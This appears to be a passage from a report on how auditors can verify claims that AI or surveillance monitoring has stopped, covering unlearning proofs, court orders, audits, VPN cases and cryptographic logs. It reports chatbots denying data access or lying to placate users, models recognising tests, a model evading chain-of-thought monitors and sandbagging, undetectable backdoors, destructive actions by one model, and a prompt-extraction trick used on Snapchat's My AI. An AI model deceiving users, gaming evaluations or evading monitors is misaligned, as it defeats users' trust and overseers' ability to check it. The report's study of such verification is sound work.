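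3. It attaches a SNARK, a type of cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, which others can check without seeing the private data.
4. It adds the record's hash to a list of deleted records. Every later proof has to show that the training dataset contains nothing on that list.

If the cryptography holds, the operator cannot put a record back after removing it and collecting the proof. Fixing the training method in advance may also leave the operator less freedom to choose convenient batches, provided it cannot influence the random numbers that select them.

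The proof covers only the committed dataset, so the operator could keep a copy of the record elsewhere. The operator could also add the same picture again under an invented user's name, and the scheme would treat it as a new record. The proof also does not establish which model answers users' questions. A contractor could show auditors the model that had unlearned a woman's face and let the police use the old one. Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge all three gaps and treat them as separate problems.

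The list of deleted records is also the kind of trace that Garg and colleagues want to eliminate. If its entries were hashes of plain number plates, anyone could hash every possible plate and see which ones people had asked to remove.

Computing time is another obstacle. For a simple statistical model trained on 100 records of ten numbers each, proving the training took about four and a half minutes, and proving that ten records had been removed by retraining took five minutes. For a neural network with only four hidden neurons, proving the training took 24 minutes. The models behind chat services have billions of parameters, so this 2022 implementation is far from able to handle them. Running the unlearning in a trusted execution environment would be more practical, but the proof would then depend on the chip's signing key remaining secret.

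### A court order to keep deleted chats

All these methods assume that the operator is free to delete the data. OpenAI lost that freedom on 13 May 2025, when US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including chats that users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that users' chats might contain evidence.

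OpenAI's policy was to erase deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. After the order, a chat that a user deleted would still have disappeared from their view, but OpenAI had to keep it. The company objected to the order and explained it publicly in early June, about three weeks after the judge issued it. It said that it was storing the data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it, but users had no way to verify this.

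Garg and colleagues had anticipated such conflicts, since a company may have to preserve data as evidence in a trial. An operator can therefore promise deletion sincerely and be unable to keep that promise a month later, even if its software works. An auditor who had approved OpenAI's deletion software in April 2025 would have needed to check again in May, and to ask about court orders as well as code.

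According to OpenAI, the order did not affect business customers whose agreements said it would not retain their data, because it had none to preserve. For ordinary users, the court ended the general duty to keep newly deleted chats as of 26 September 2025, except for certain accounts, but OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved.

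## Whether the AI's own account can count as evidence

If a user asked ChatGPT in early June 2025 whether her deleted chats were gone, it might have told her that OpenAI erases them within 30 days. That was the company's normal policy, but the court order had suspended it. ChatGPT had no information about the change unless it searched the news or OpenAI had added the order to its instructions.

An AI overseer may falsely tell someone "I am not monitoring you" because the model does not know what the operator records, because the operator told it to say so, or because it deceives people without being told to. An auditor who inspects the model may be able to expose an instruction or a deception, but however well she understands the model, she cannot expose recording that it has no information about.

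### Recording outside the model

A chatbot may have no information about who else receives what a user types, such as the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found other companies' advertising and analytics trackers collecting the context of conversations on AI chat platforms, several of which state in their privacy notices that they do not sell or share user data for targeted advertising. On services including DeepSeek, Kimi and Quillbot, trackers read the page title, which a chat service can generate from the user's words. The model takes no part in this tracking, so it could not warn the user.

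An AI may also not know what data its add-ons collect. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of network traffic from the 20 most popular chatbots, cites audits of the outside services that customised versions of ChatGPT can call. Only 5.8 per cent of those services disclosed their data collection in their privacy policies, so a model could not learn from the policies what the rest collected.

Researchers disagree about how much self-knowledge models have. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) collects evidence that they have some real access to their own states, such as being able to partly predict which questions they are likely to answer correctly and to describe habits they acquired in training. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) is more sceptical that models can predict their own behaviour, because the text a model first learns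 from contains no examples of it. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) reports that, with extra training, a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can, but only on simple tasks.

This disagreement matters for detecting deception, but much less for detecting recording that happens outside the model.

Chatbots also sometimes claim to have stored data when they have not. Digital Watch's *Google's Gemini admitted lying to placate a user* describes a retired software engineer who asked Gemini 3 Flash whether it had kept his medical information. It answered yes, but later said it had made this up to "placate" him. That explanation is weak evidence of why it gave the first answer, since the same model produced both.

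### Snapchat's My AI

In April 2023, Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, told users that it did not know where they were. David An, a student and software developer, got it to reveal its hidden instructions by asking it to ignore them and repeat their opening lines. Kahn and Robison (2023) report in *Snap's 'My AI' chatbot tells users it doesn't know their location* that the instructions included the user's city and local time, and an order not to mention the location "unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue". When An asked My AI whether it knew his location, it replied that it had no access to that information.

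My AI was instructed not to bring up the location, but it wasn't instructed to deny having it, so the denial may have been the model's own addition. Snap said that the chatbot was experimental and could give incorrect answers. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, objected to calling it a liar, because lying requires intent and, in her view, chatbots have none. Whether or not the chatbot lied, a user who asked if it had her location got a wrong answer. She would have learned more from Snap's written description of My AI, which disclosed that it had access to users' cities.

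Some users asked a better question, one that the chatbot needed their location to answer correctly. In one widely shared exchange, My AI denied knowing a user's location and then told him where the nearest McDonald's was. Like a planted fact, this question can provide good evidence that a chatbot has the information but not that it lacks it, because a chatbot that declines to name a restaurant may still have the user's city. 80 Level's *Facebook's ChatGPT-Like AI Knows Your Location* describes a similar exchange with Meta AI, though it relies on one user's screenshots.

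Snap then said that My AI might take a while to register that a user had stopped sharing her location, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Snap did not say how long. A user who had just turned off location sharing therefore could not assume that the chatbot had lost access, even if it told her so.

### What a denial is worth

A denial can change a reasonable person's estimate only slightly. Suppose, for example, that a user thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that monitoring continues. If it has stopped, the chatbot says so 95 per cent of the time and wrongly claims to be monitoring her the other 5 per cent, much as Gemini wrongly claimed to have stored data.

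If monitoring continues, she assumes an 80 per cent chance that the model has no information about it and answers as it would if monitoring had stopped. She allows a 10 per cent chance that it has the information but denies the monitoring, and a 10 per cent chance that it admits it. Then:

P(denial if monitoring continues) = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.86

P(monitoring continues after a denial) = (0.30 × 0.86) / (0.30 × 0.86 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.28

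A denial lowers her estimate only from 30 to 28 per cent, so it should hardly reassure her. An admission would raise it to about 55 per cent, which would give her good reason to investigate.

An operator could give the assistant an audit trail of its access to data, so that it could look up what it had accessed instead of producing a plausible reply. Huynh and Moreau (2023), in *Why Are Conversational Assistants Still Black Boxes?*, modified Mycroft, an open-source voice assistant, to keep such a trail. They argue that Amazon and Google could do the same for their assistants with existing technology, and that not doing so is a business decision. An auditor would have to check the trail like any other log, because the trail would be the evidence rather than the assistant's answer.

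### Models that recognise a test

An auditor who suspects deception can question the overseer in many situations and compare its answers with the records. This works only if the overseer behaves the same way during an audit as in ordinary use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 746 interactions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores show how well the models can recognise tests when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

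Other evidence suggests that models sometimes do recognise when they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test more often as training went on, rising from 20 to 80 per cent of cases. They also cite Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

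Recognising a test can change what a model does. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with artificial situations. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour in the original tests depended on recognising them. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so the experiment did not reveal a hidden malicious character.

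*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often talked about being tested that the results were unreliable. If an overseer talked about being tested that often, a city that had hired an auditor to question it might get no answer.

### Reading a model's reasoning

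Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If an overseer's chain of thought included a plan to deny that it was recording someone, an auditor could read that plan. OpenAI uses automated monitors to look for signs of misbehaviour in chains of thought.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the fuller safety report, which calls the decrease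 in monitorability "substantial".

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no evidence that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking reasoning and judged it less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. But an operator that wanted its overseer to conceal monitoring could give it much the same instruction as OpenAI's testers did. The adversarial results are therefore more relevant to an auditor than the model's average conduct.

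Future designs may leave less reasoning to read. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can pass its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Several experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps, though they were not necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

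### Reading a model's internal activity

One such method is to measure the model's internal activity while it produces an answer. Heidari and colleagues did this with a probe, a simple formula that turns that activity into a score. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one prompt of each pair that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then averaged the difference in internal activity over the pairs to get the direction that the probe measures.

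They then tried the probe on ordinary conversations and on questions from a standard honesty test. In all six open models they examined, it separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to the honesty questions gave no sign that the model recognised a test. The probe's score correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether a response mentioned testing. Honesty questions differ from ordinary chat in style, so the probe may partly have measured that difference. Even so, someone who read only the responses would have missed a distinction present in the models' internal activity.

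Anthropic's measurements of Claude Mythos Preview show a similar mismatch. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's safety report, breaks down the individual turns of its test conversations:

| Sign that the model recognised a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in its internal activity | 9.4% |
| In its internal activity only | 6.5% |
| In its words only | 0.8% |
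| In both | 0.3% |

An auditor reading the model's words would have found signs in 1.1 per cent of turns, while one measuring its internal activity would have found clear signs in 6.8 per cent. Each would have missed cases that the other found. Anthropic thought the overall rate was low enough that, together with other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour.

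Internal measurements can also help show whether a model is being honest. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* describes evidence that models contain information about their own errors that their self-assessments do not use. An outside measurement might recover this information when a direct question does not. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A similar analysis might reveal that an overseer was answering "I am not recording you" while internally representing that it was.

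An auditor could check whether the AI was lying only with access to the internals of the model in use. Even a perfect lie detector would show only that the AI's answer was sincere, and a sincere answer could still be wrong.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains certain models can plant behaviours in them that no efficient inspection can find.

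*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this does not apply to every way of planting a behaviour. If the secret condition that triggers the behaviour enters the model only through the labels of its training examples, an auditor with full access can reconstruct that condition. The auditor needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, which may be hard to obtain. The result also gives little reassurance about an untrustworthy operator that trains its own overseer, because the operator can use methods that the proof does not cover.

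### Yampolskiy's argument about advanced AI

The general overseer might be far more capable than any auditor. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that people cannot reliably monitor advanced AI systems. He means people watching AI, not AI watching people, and he defines monitorability as the ability to predict a system's advanced capabilities before they appear. In his notation, if I is the set of inputs to system A and U is its set of possible advanced capabilities, a monitor has to supply a function:

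M(A): I → P(U)

P(U) contains every combination of those capabilities. For each input, a perfect monitor would say in advance which combination might result.

Yampolskiy gives several reasons why nobody could do this. Large models acquire unplanned skills, which their developers may discover only when someone happens to ask for them. People react too slowly to supervise fast systems. Some processes may also be computationally irreducible, meaning nobody can find out what they will do faster than by running them. An AI might cooperate until it was powerful enough to stop, or change its behaviour because it recognised that someone was watching. He also cites the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues. He thinks these limits apply even if the monitor is another AI.

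His conclusion is narrower than the word "unmonitorable" suggests. He accepts that people may be able to predict some capabilities, and one of his arguments rests partly on his definition, which counts a property as emergent only if nobody could have detected it in advance. More importantly, an auditor who checks whether 212 cameras recorded anyone in April is asking about past events on known devices, so she doesn't have to predict what the overseer might learn to do next year.

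Some of his reasons still apply, such as the risk that an AI behaves differently under observation. His argument is also directly relevant to a claim that an overseer can no longer resume monitoring, because the overseer may find a way to restart the cameras that an auditor did not think of.

### Checking a more capable system

A weaker party can sometimes check a stronger one's work because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding the two large primes whose product is a given 600-digit number may be beyond any existing computer, but a laptop can check two proposed factors almost instantly by multiplying them.

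An interactive proof extends this idea to claims that nobody can check in one step. A prover makes a claim, and a verifier tests it by asking random questions. Even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a tiny, known chance of getting a false claim accepted.

Suppose an operator held 18 old pictures and says it has deleted them all. Its log, which the auditor has, records these deletions:

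| | Monday (y = 0) | Tuesday (y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Server A (x = 0) | 3 | 5 |
| Server B (x = 1) | 2 | 7 |

The true total is 17, so one picture is missing from the log. The formula f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy gives the four entries when x and y are 0 or 1, but it also has values for other numbers. If the operator honestly claims a total of 17, the proof runs as follows:

1. The operator sends a formula for each server's total, g(x) = 8 + x. The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 9 = 17.
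2. She draws a random whole number from 0 to 999,999. Suppose it is 10, for which g(10) = 18. The operator replies with a second formula, h(y) = f(10, y) = 32y − 7. She checks that h(0) + h(1) = −7 + 25 = 18.
3. She draws another random number, say 4, and finds h(4) = 121. She then calculates f(10, 4) from the log. It is also 121, so she accepts the claim.

If the operator claims 18 instead, its first formula has to be false, because the two server totals must now add up to 18. It might send 8 + 2x, which gives server totals of 8 and 10. This formula agrees with the true one only at x = 0. When the auditor draws 10, the false formula gives 28 instead of the true 18, so the operator needs a false second formula to match. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each false formula agrees with the true one for at most one of the million numbers she could draw, and the operator's chance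 of escaping detection is at most 2 in a million. More computing power would not improve that chance, because the operator has to send each formula before it learns the number.

An auditor could add up four entries herself, but the method is also practical for large tables. A table of about a million entries (2²⁰) needs only 20 rounds of this kind, and similar proofs cover much harder calculations than sums. If the log is private, the operator can publish a short cryptographic commitment to it, such as a hash, and prove the final value without showing her the entries. Using this commitment requires assuming that the operator's computing power is limited, because a hash is much shorter than the log and an operator with unlimited power could find a different log with the same hash.

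Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using proofs of correct computation to guard against the hidden behaviours they describe. A company that trains a model could prove that it followed an agreed procedure. An attacker can plant some of these behaviours by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so the verifier would also have to supply those numbers or make sure they were fair. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training itself. The method suits a customer who specifies the training and rents only the computing power. It is much harder to apply when the company also designs the model, as the operator of an overseer might.

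An interactive proof also cannot show that the data it starts from are accurate. In the example, it establishes that the log's entries add up to 17, not that anyone deleted 17 pictures. If the operator had invented an eighteenth deletion before handing over the log, the proof would have confirmed a total of 18. An undeclared microphone would add no entry, so the total would be correct whether or not one existed. A highly capable overseer would gain no advantage in the arithmetic, but it might be very good at choosing where to hide the microphone. To find it, an auditor would need permission or legal power to search buildings, trace cables and question staff.

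## Independent auditors, courts and penalties

An auditor with the operator's permission or legal power to inspect the overseer's systems can give thousands of residents evidence that none of them could collect alone. How much they can rely on it depends on who pays the auditor, what the auditor may inspect, when the inspection takes place, and what happens to an operator caught lying.

### What an audit has to include

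*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and dozens of colleagues (2026), sets out conditions for auditing the most advanced AI companies. It addresses safety and security, but most of its conditions also suit an audit of a claim that monitoring has stopped.

The auditor's fee must not depend on her findings. Brundage and colleagues add that this rule is not enough if she hopes the company will hire her again. They want auditors to earn their income from many clients, disclose financial ties, and wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. For the more demanding audits, someone other than the audited company should pay.

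An auditor needs access to code, hardware, staff and contracts. The code shows what the software does, and attestation can help her confirm that a particular machine is running it. But an engineer may know of a test server that isn't on any list, and a contract may entitle a state police force to a copy of every scan. In several cities that left Flock, cameras came back on because of a maintenance arrangement, which an auditor who read only the camera's software would have missed. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

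The auditor also has to publish which cameras, servers, organisations and dates she examined and which she did not. Otherwise readers may mistake a finding about one part for a finding about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

### Why a clean report goes out of date

Suppose an auditor correctly finds all of a city's cameras off on 1 March, and that on each later day there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody turns them back on for good. The chance that they are still off is 74 per cent (0.99³⁰) after 30 days and about 40 per cent after 90, so by June the audit is weak evidence that the cameras are off.

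Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about AI systems can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose certificates that lapse automatically when something important changes, such as the model version. For a camera network, the triggers might include a software update, a new contractor or a maintenance order.

Repeated visits help most if the operator cannot predict them. Suppose an operator secretly monitors people on 10 per cent of days. An auditor who visits on 12 random days a year has a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of being there on at least one day when monitoring takes place. If the operator knows the 12 dates in advance, it can avoid monitoring on those days.

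### Inspecting a sample of cameras

An auditor can seldom open every device, so she has to draw conclusions from a sample. Suppose a city lists 1,000 cameras and says they are all off, but 10 are secretly active. If she inspects 100 at random, the chance that she finds at least one active camera is:

P(at least one) = 1 − C(990, 100) / C(1000, 100) ≈ 0.65

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cameras from n. She would need to inspect about 260 cameras to raise the chance to 95 per cent. If only one camera were active, a sample of 100 would include it 10 per cent of the time, and she would need to inspect 950 to reach 95 per cent.

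These figures assume that she recognises every active camera she inspects. If she recognises only half of them, her chance with a sample of 100 falls from 65 to about 40 per cent. The figures also assume that she chooses the random sample herself and that nobody switches off the other 900 cameras when she starts work.

An auditor who samples only from the city's list of declared cameras cannot find a camera that is missing from it. To check whether the list is complete, she has to sample something else, such as street corners. If she visits randomly chosen corners and finds 40 cameras, two of which are not on the list, she can estimate that the city has failed to declare about 5 per cent of its visible cameras. This method cannot count cameras hidden too well for her to see.

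### How nuclear inspectors look for undeclared sites

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with incomplete lists for decades. Most states declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the accounts with a simple balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the result is larger than measurement errors can explain, some material may have gone elsewhere. The balance covers only declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly checking its declared material.

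The agency has since tried to judge whether declarations are complete as well as correct. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement approved in 1997, states give the IAEA much more information and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust. In 2003, dust samples from a workshop in Tehran contained particles of enriched uranium that did not fit Iran's declarations. But an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, had publicly revealed the country's enrichment plant at Natanz the year before.

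Camera auditors can use nuclear inspectors' methods of visiting at short notice and drawing on outside information. They cannot check for missing material, as inspectors do with uranium, because copying a picture leaves the original in place. The nearest equivalent is to account for computing power, since computing time spent on one task is not available for another. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing the chips a company owns with the work it says they did, to find large undisclosed uses. This comparison might expose an overseer that secretly analysed a city's video, but probably not one that saved a few pages of text a day.

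### No-logs claims by VPN companies

Virtual private networks (VPNs) show how paid audits compare with tests that the operator did not arrange. A VPN sends its customers' internet traffic through its own servers, which hides their addresses from the websites they visit but leaves the VPN company well placed to record what they do. Many companies promise to keep no logs, but customers cannot check this.

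Surfshark (2025) published an auditor's report on its no-logs policy. The auditor tested physical security and access rights, among other things, and gave "reasonable assurance", the higher of the two usual levels in auditing. The auditor gave this assurance as of 10 June 2025 and stated that the work provides none for any other period. NordVPN describes its sixth assessment, by the accounting firm Deloitte, as "point-in-time". The assessment ran for 33 days, from 10 November to 12 December 2025, and the company does not publish excerpts from the report. Nothing suggests that NordVPN behaves differently at other times, but this audit could not rule that out.

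Police have sometimes tested companies' promises not to keep logs, without the companies inviting them to. In 2017, PureVPN stated in its privacy policy that it did not "keep any logs", according to The Next Web's *PureVPN’s ‘non-existent’ logs used to track, arrest alleged internet stalker* (2017). That October, the US Department of Justice accused Ryan Lin of cyberstalking. According to an FBI affidavit in the department's *Criminal Complaint* against him, PureVPN had matched one customer to the internet addresses of Lin's home and workplace.

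ProPrivacy, a VPN review site, says that PureVPN did disclose in its policy that it kept connection logs. If so, the company had denied recording what customers did online but kept enough data to identify them. Customers could have misread that promise much as Google's users misread Google's.

Lin had doubted such claims himself. The US Department of Justice document quotes his reply four months earlier to IPVanish, a rival service that advertised a "strict zero log policy". He argued that a VPN must keep logs if it can limit customers' connections or measure their data use. This is a reasonable inference from visible behaviour, although a server could count connections in memory and then discard the count. He was right about IPVanish. IAPP's *Your VPN could be a privacy trap* reports that when US investigators demanded records on one customer, the company supplied a name, an email address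 and connection logs.

Mullvad VPN says that at least six Swedish police officers came to its office in April 2023 to seize computers with customer data, and left without any because none existed. This is stronger evidence than an audit the company had ordered, because the police chose the time and wanted to find something. But by Mullvad's account, the officers left after the company had shown them how its service worked and they had consulted a prosecutor. The demonstration seems to have persuaded them without a laboratory examination of any seized machines.

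In February 2026, Dutch authorities seized a server from the VPN company Windscribe. TechRadar's *Dutch authorities seized one of Windscribe VPN's servers* explains that a server that keeps all its data in working memory loses that data when the power goes off. But commenters on Tom's Hardware's *Dutch authorities allegedly seize VPN server without a warrant* pointed out that investigators can keep a seized machine running and copy its memory. Early reports did not establish whether the authorities found anything.

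Three months later, police closed First VPN, a service that advertised to criminals and promised to store no data about them. Eurojust (2026), the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, says investigators had gained access before the service went offline and obtained traffic data from users who thought they were safe. The Record reports that they also obtained its user database, which exposed thousands of people. According to the Dutch police's *First VPN criminal VPN service taken offline*, every user then received a message that the police had identified them.

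The database contradicts First VPN's promise to store nothing about users. The access to live traffic would have exposed users even if the service had kept no records. An operator can stop monitoring its customers while somebody else monitors them through its servers, so an audit has to check for intruders as well as logs.

No one can tell from these cases how many no-logs promises are true, because police investigate suspected crimes rather than choosing VPN companies at random, and a company that fails a private audit may never publish the result.

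### Judges and inspectors of intelligence agencies

Judges and official inspectors have legal powers that a VPN company's auditor lacks, but they have often learned of violations years late. From 2006, the NSA collected telephone records in bulk under court orders. Staff were allowed to search the records only for numbers that they had reasonable, specific grounds to suspect were linked to terrorism. In January 2009, government lawyers told the court that an automated system had been comparing each day's new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met that standard.

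Judge Reggie Walton wrote that March that the government had repeatedly described the system to the court inaccurately, and that a central part of the privacy protections had never worked effectively. The court had relied on those descriptions when it renewed the programme many times. Once it learned they were inaccurate, it made the NSA seek approval for searches case by case.

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in January 2023 that the security service MI5 had unlawfully held intercepted data between late 2014 and April 2019, because MI5 lacked proper safeguards for storing and deleting it. MI5 staff had known about the problem for years before the service reported it to the official inspector in early 2019. The same tribunal had ruled in 2016 that British agencies' bulk collection of communications data had been unlawful from 1998 until the government publicly acknowledged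 it in 2015. The tribunal heard both cases because campaign groups brought them.

In the American case and at MI5, the overseers relied on the agency to tell them what was wrong. They could demand any document they knew to ask for, but the agency's description of its systems largely determined what they asked. An inspector who can log in and run her own searches relies less on that description.

### A public record of secret court orders

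Secrecy makes some of these failures hard to avoid, since a court can't tell people that the police are tapping their phones. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for US court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. The system lets the public check parts of the process without learning who the targets are. Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, affecting 57,392 accounts.

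Judges often seal these orders, keeping them secret for a time, and then forget to unseal them. Abuse can also go unnoticed. A Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a romantic interest.

The design relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment, such as the hash of a document with a random string added, hides the document but lets its author prove later what it said. The parties post their commitments to a public append-only log:

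1. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it, with the date on which the secrecy ends.
2. The police or other agency posts a commitment to its request for data. It attaches a zero-knowledge argument, a cryptographic proof that the request matches a judge's order, which reveals nothing else about either document.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a similar argument that it supplied only what the order covers.
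4. When the secrecy ends, anyone can ask the judge to reveal the order and can check it against the commitment.

A forged signature on paper would no longer have been enough for the Brooklyn prosecutor. A valid argument would have required a request that matched a judge's posted commitment, and no judge would have posted one.

The courts can also publish totals without revealing any single judge's figures. Suppose one judge issued 7 orders and another issued 5. Each splits her number into three random-looking shares that add up to it, ignoring hundreds, and sends one share to each of three higher courts:

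| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Sum, ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 41 | 88 | 78 | 7 |
| Second judge | 60 | 12 | 33 | 5 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 11 | 12 |

Each court adds up the shares it holds, and the three results give the true total of 12. No court can work out either judge's number from its own shares. Frankle and colleagues use twelve appeal courts for this calculation. In their tests, the twelve-party version totalled the numbers from 1,000 judges, slightly more than the federal courts have, in less than 20 seconds.

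The cryptography applies only to what people post to the log. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology alone can make log entries match real events. A company can report an agency that sends it an unlogged request, and an agency can report a company that hands over too much data. But if the two collude, they can post nothing, and nobody will see a gap in the log. Frankle and colleagues' last safeguard is a trial judge, who can ask whether the log contains the proper entries for the evidence. This doesn't help people whose data never reach a courtroom, as is usual when an overseer only watches them.

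### What the law reaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the monitoring of individuals. Anyone can ask an organisation whether it is processing their personal data and, if so, request a copy. National regulators can carry out audits, enter premises, examine equipment and order processing to stop. The answer to an individual's request still comes from the organisation itself, but a false one carries a legal risk, so a denial is somewhat stronger evidence than a press release. The regulation doesn't cover national security, and police fall under a separate EU directive.

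The EU's AI Act classifies systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. Employers will have to tell workers before using one and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026, and they now apply from 2 December 2027. The duties mostly concern the start of monitoring, and the Act does not require an employer to prove to workers that it has switched a system off. Developers of workplace systems will generally assess their own compliance instead of hiring an outside body. The Act has also banned most systems that infer workers' emotions since February 2025. Employers that used such software before then should have stopped, but their workers have no certificate confirming that they did.

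American measures on AI auditing mostly address risks other than surveillance. Illinois' SB 315 concerns severe harms from the most advanced models, so a camera network or an employer's keystroke software would normally fall outside it. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, provides for a public register of AI auditors. The register could help a city find a qualified auditor and complain about a bad one, but it would not entitle residents to an audit.

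In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, as part of a plan to control the pace of frontier AI development. OpenAI pledged to do the same. Such evaluators would be well placed to notice who reads users' conversations. But they are not there to check for user monitoring, so whether they may examine it and publish what they find depends on their terms of access.

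### Graded levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit establishes:

| Level | Time and access | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; black-box tests and some internal information | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
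| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to systems, internal documents, staff interviews | Hidden "shadow" systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Unforeseen methods of evasion and unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

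In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable, AAL-3 at least very difficult, and AAL-4 infeasible for now. They call their cost figures loose estimates.

The audit levels would need a wider scope to cover a claim that monitoring has stopped. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk: misuse of AI, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction. The list includes theft of user data but not an operator's monitoring of its own users. A company could therefore pass an audit at a high level while reading everyone's messages, lawfully or not, if nobody had asked the auditor to check for this.

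The first two levels also assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. This assumption may be reasonable for a company that wants help finding its mistakes. People who ask for proof that monitoring has stopped usually doubt the operator's honesty, so they need at least the third level, and perhaps the fourth if the operator is a state.

### Records that prove restraint

Checking that an overseer has stopped monitoring people can itself put their privacy at risk. To show that no officer has searched for a driver's license plate since March, a city needs a log of every search, including the plates officers did search for and when. To show that it has deleted a picture, a contractor may first have to give the auditor a copy. An operator that keeps no records, as VPN companies promise, protects its customers better but has less to show an auditor. An auditor with access to every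 camera and server could also start monitoring people itself.

Part of the remedy is to record the operator's actions in more detail than those of the person being watched. A log can record that officer 12 ran a search at 14:05 under case 381, with a cryptographic commitment in place of the plate number. If a court later orders it, the city can reveal that one entry.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies a similar idea to public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. For each application, a protected machine signs a record containing hashes of the document, a measurement of the model and its scoring rules, and the result. An appeal board can check that the agency used the declared model on the unaltered application, while applicants never see the scoring rules. Bicakci notes that this does not prove the assessment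 was fair. A signed record of a face search could likewise show which software and list the police used, but not whether they had a good reason to search.

Cryptography can also limit what investigators see. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) describes a process that takes in encrypted records about many people, narrows them down to those a warrant covers, and decrypts only those. The process must be public and open to legal challenge. Untargeted people rely less on officers' restraint under this system, but it still collects their encrypted records.

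Brundage and colleagues suggest organisational remedies, such as having auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises or showing different auditors different parts of it. Splitting the material lowers the risk of a leak but makes auditors more likely to miss a connection between the parts.

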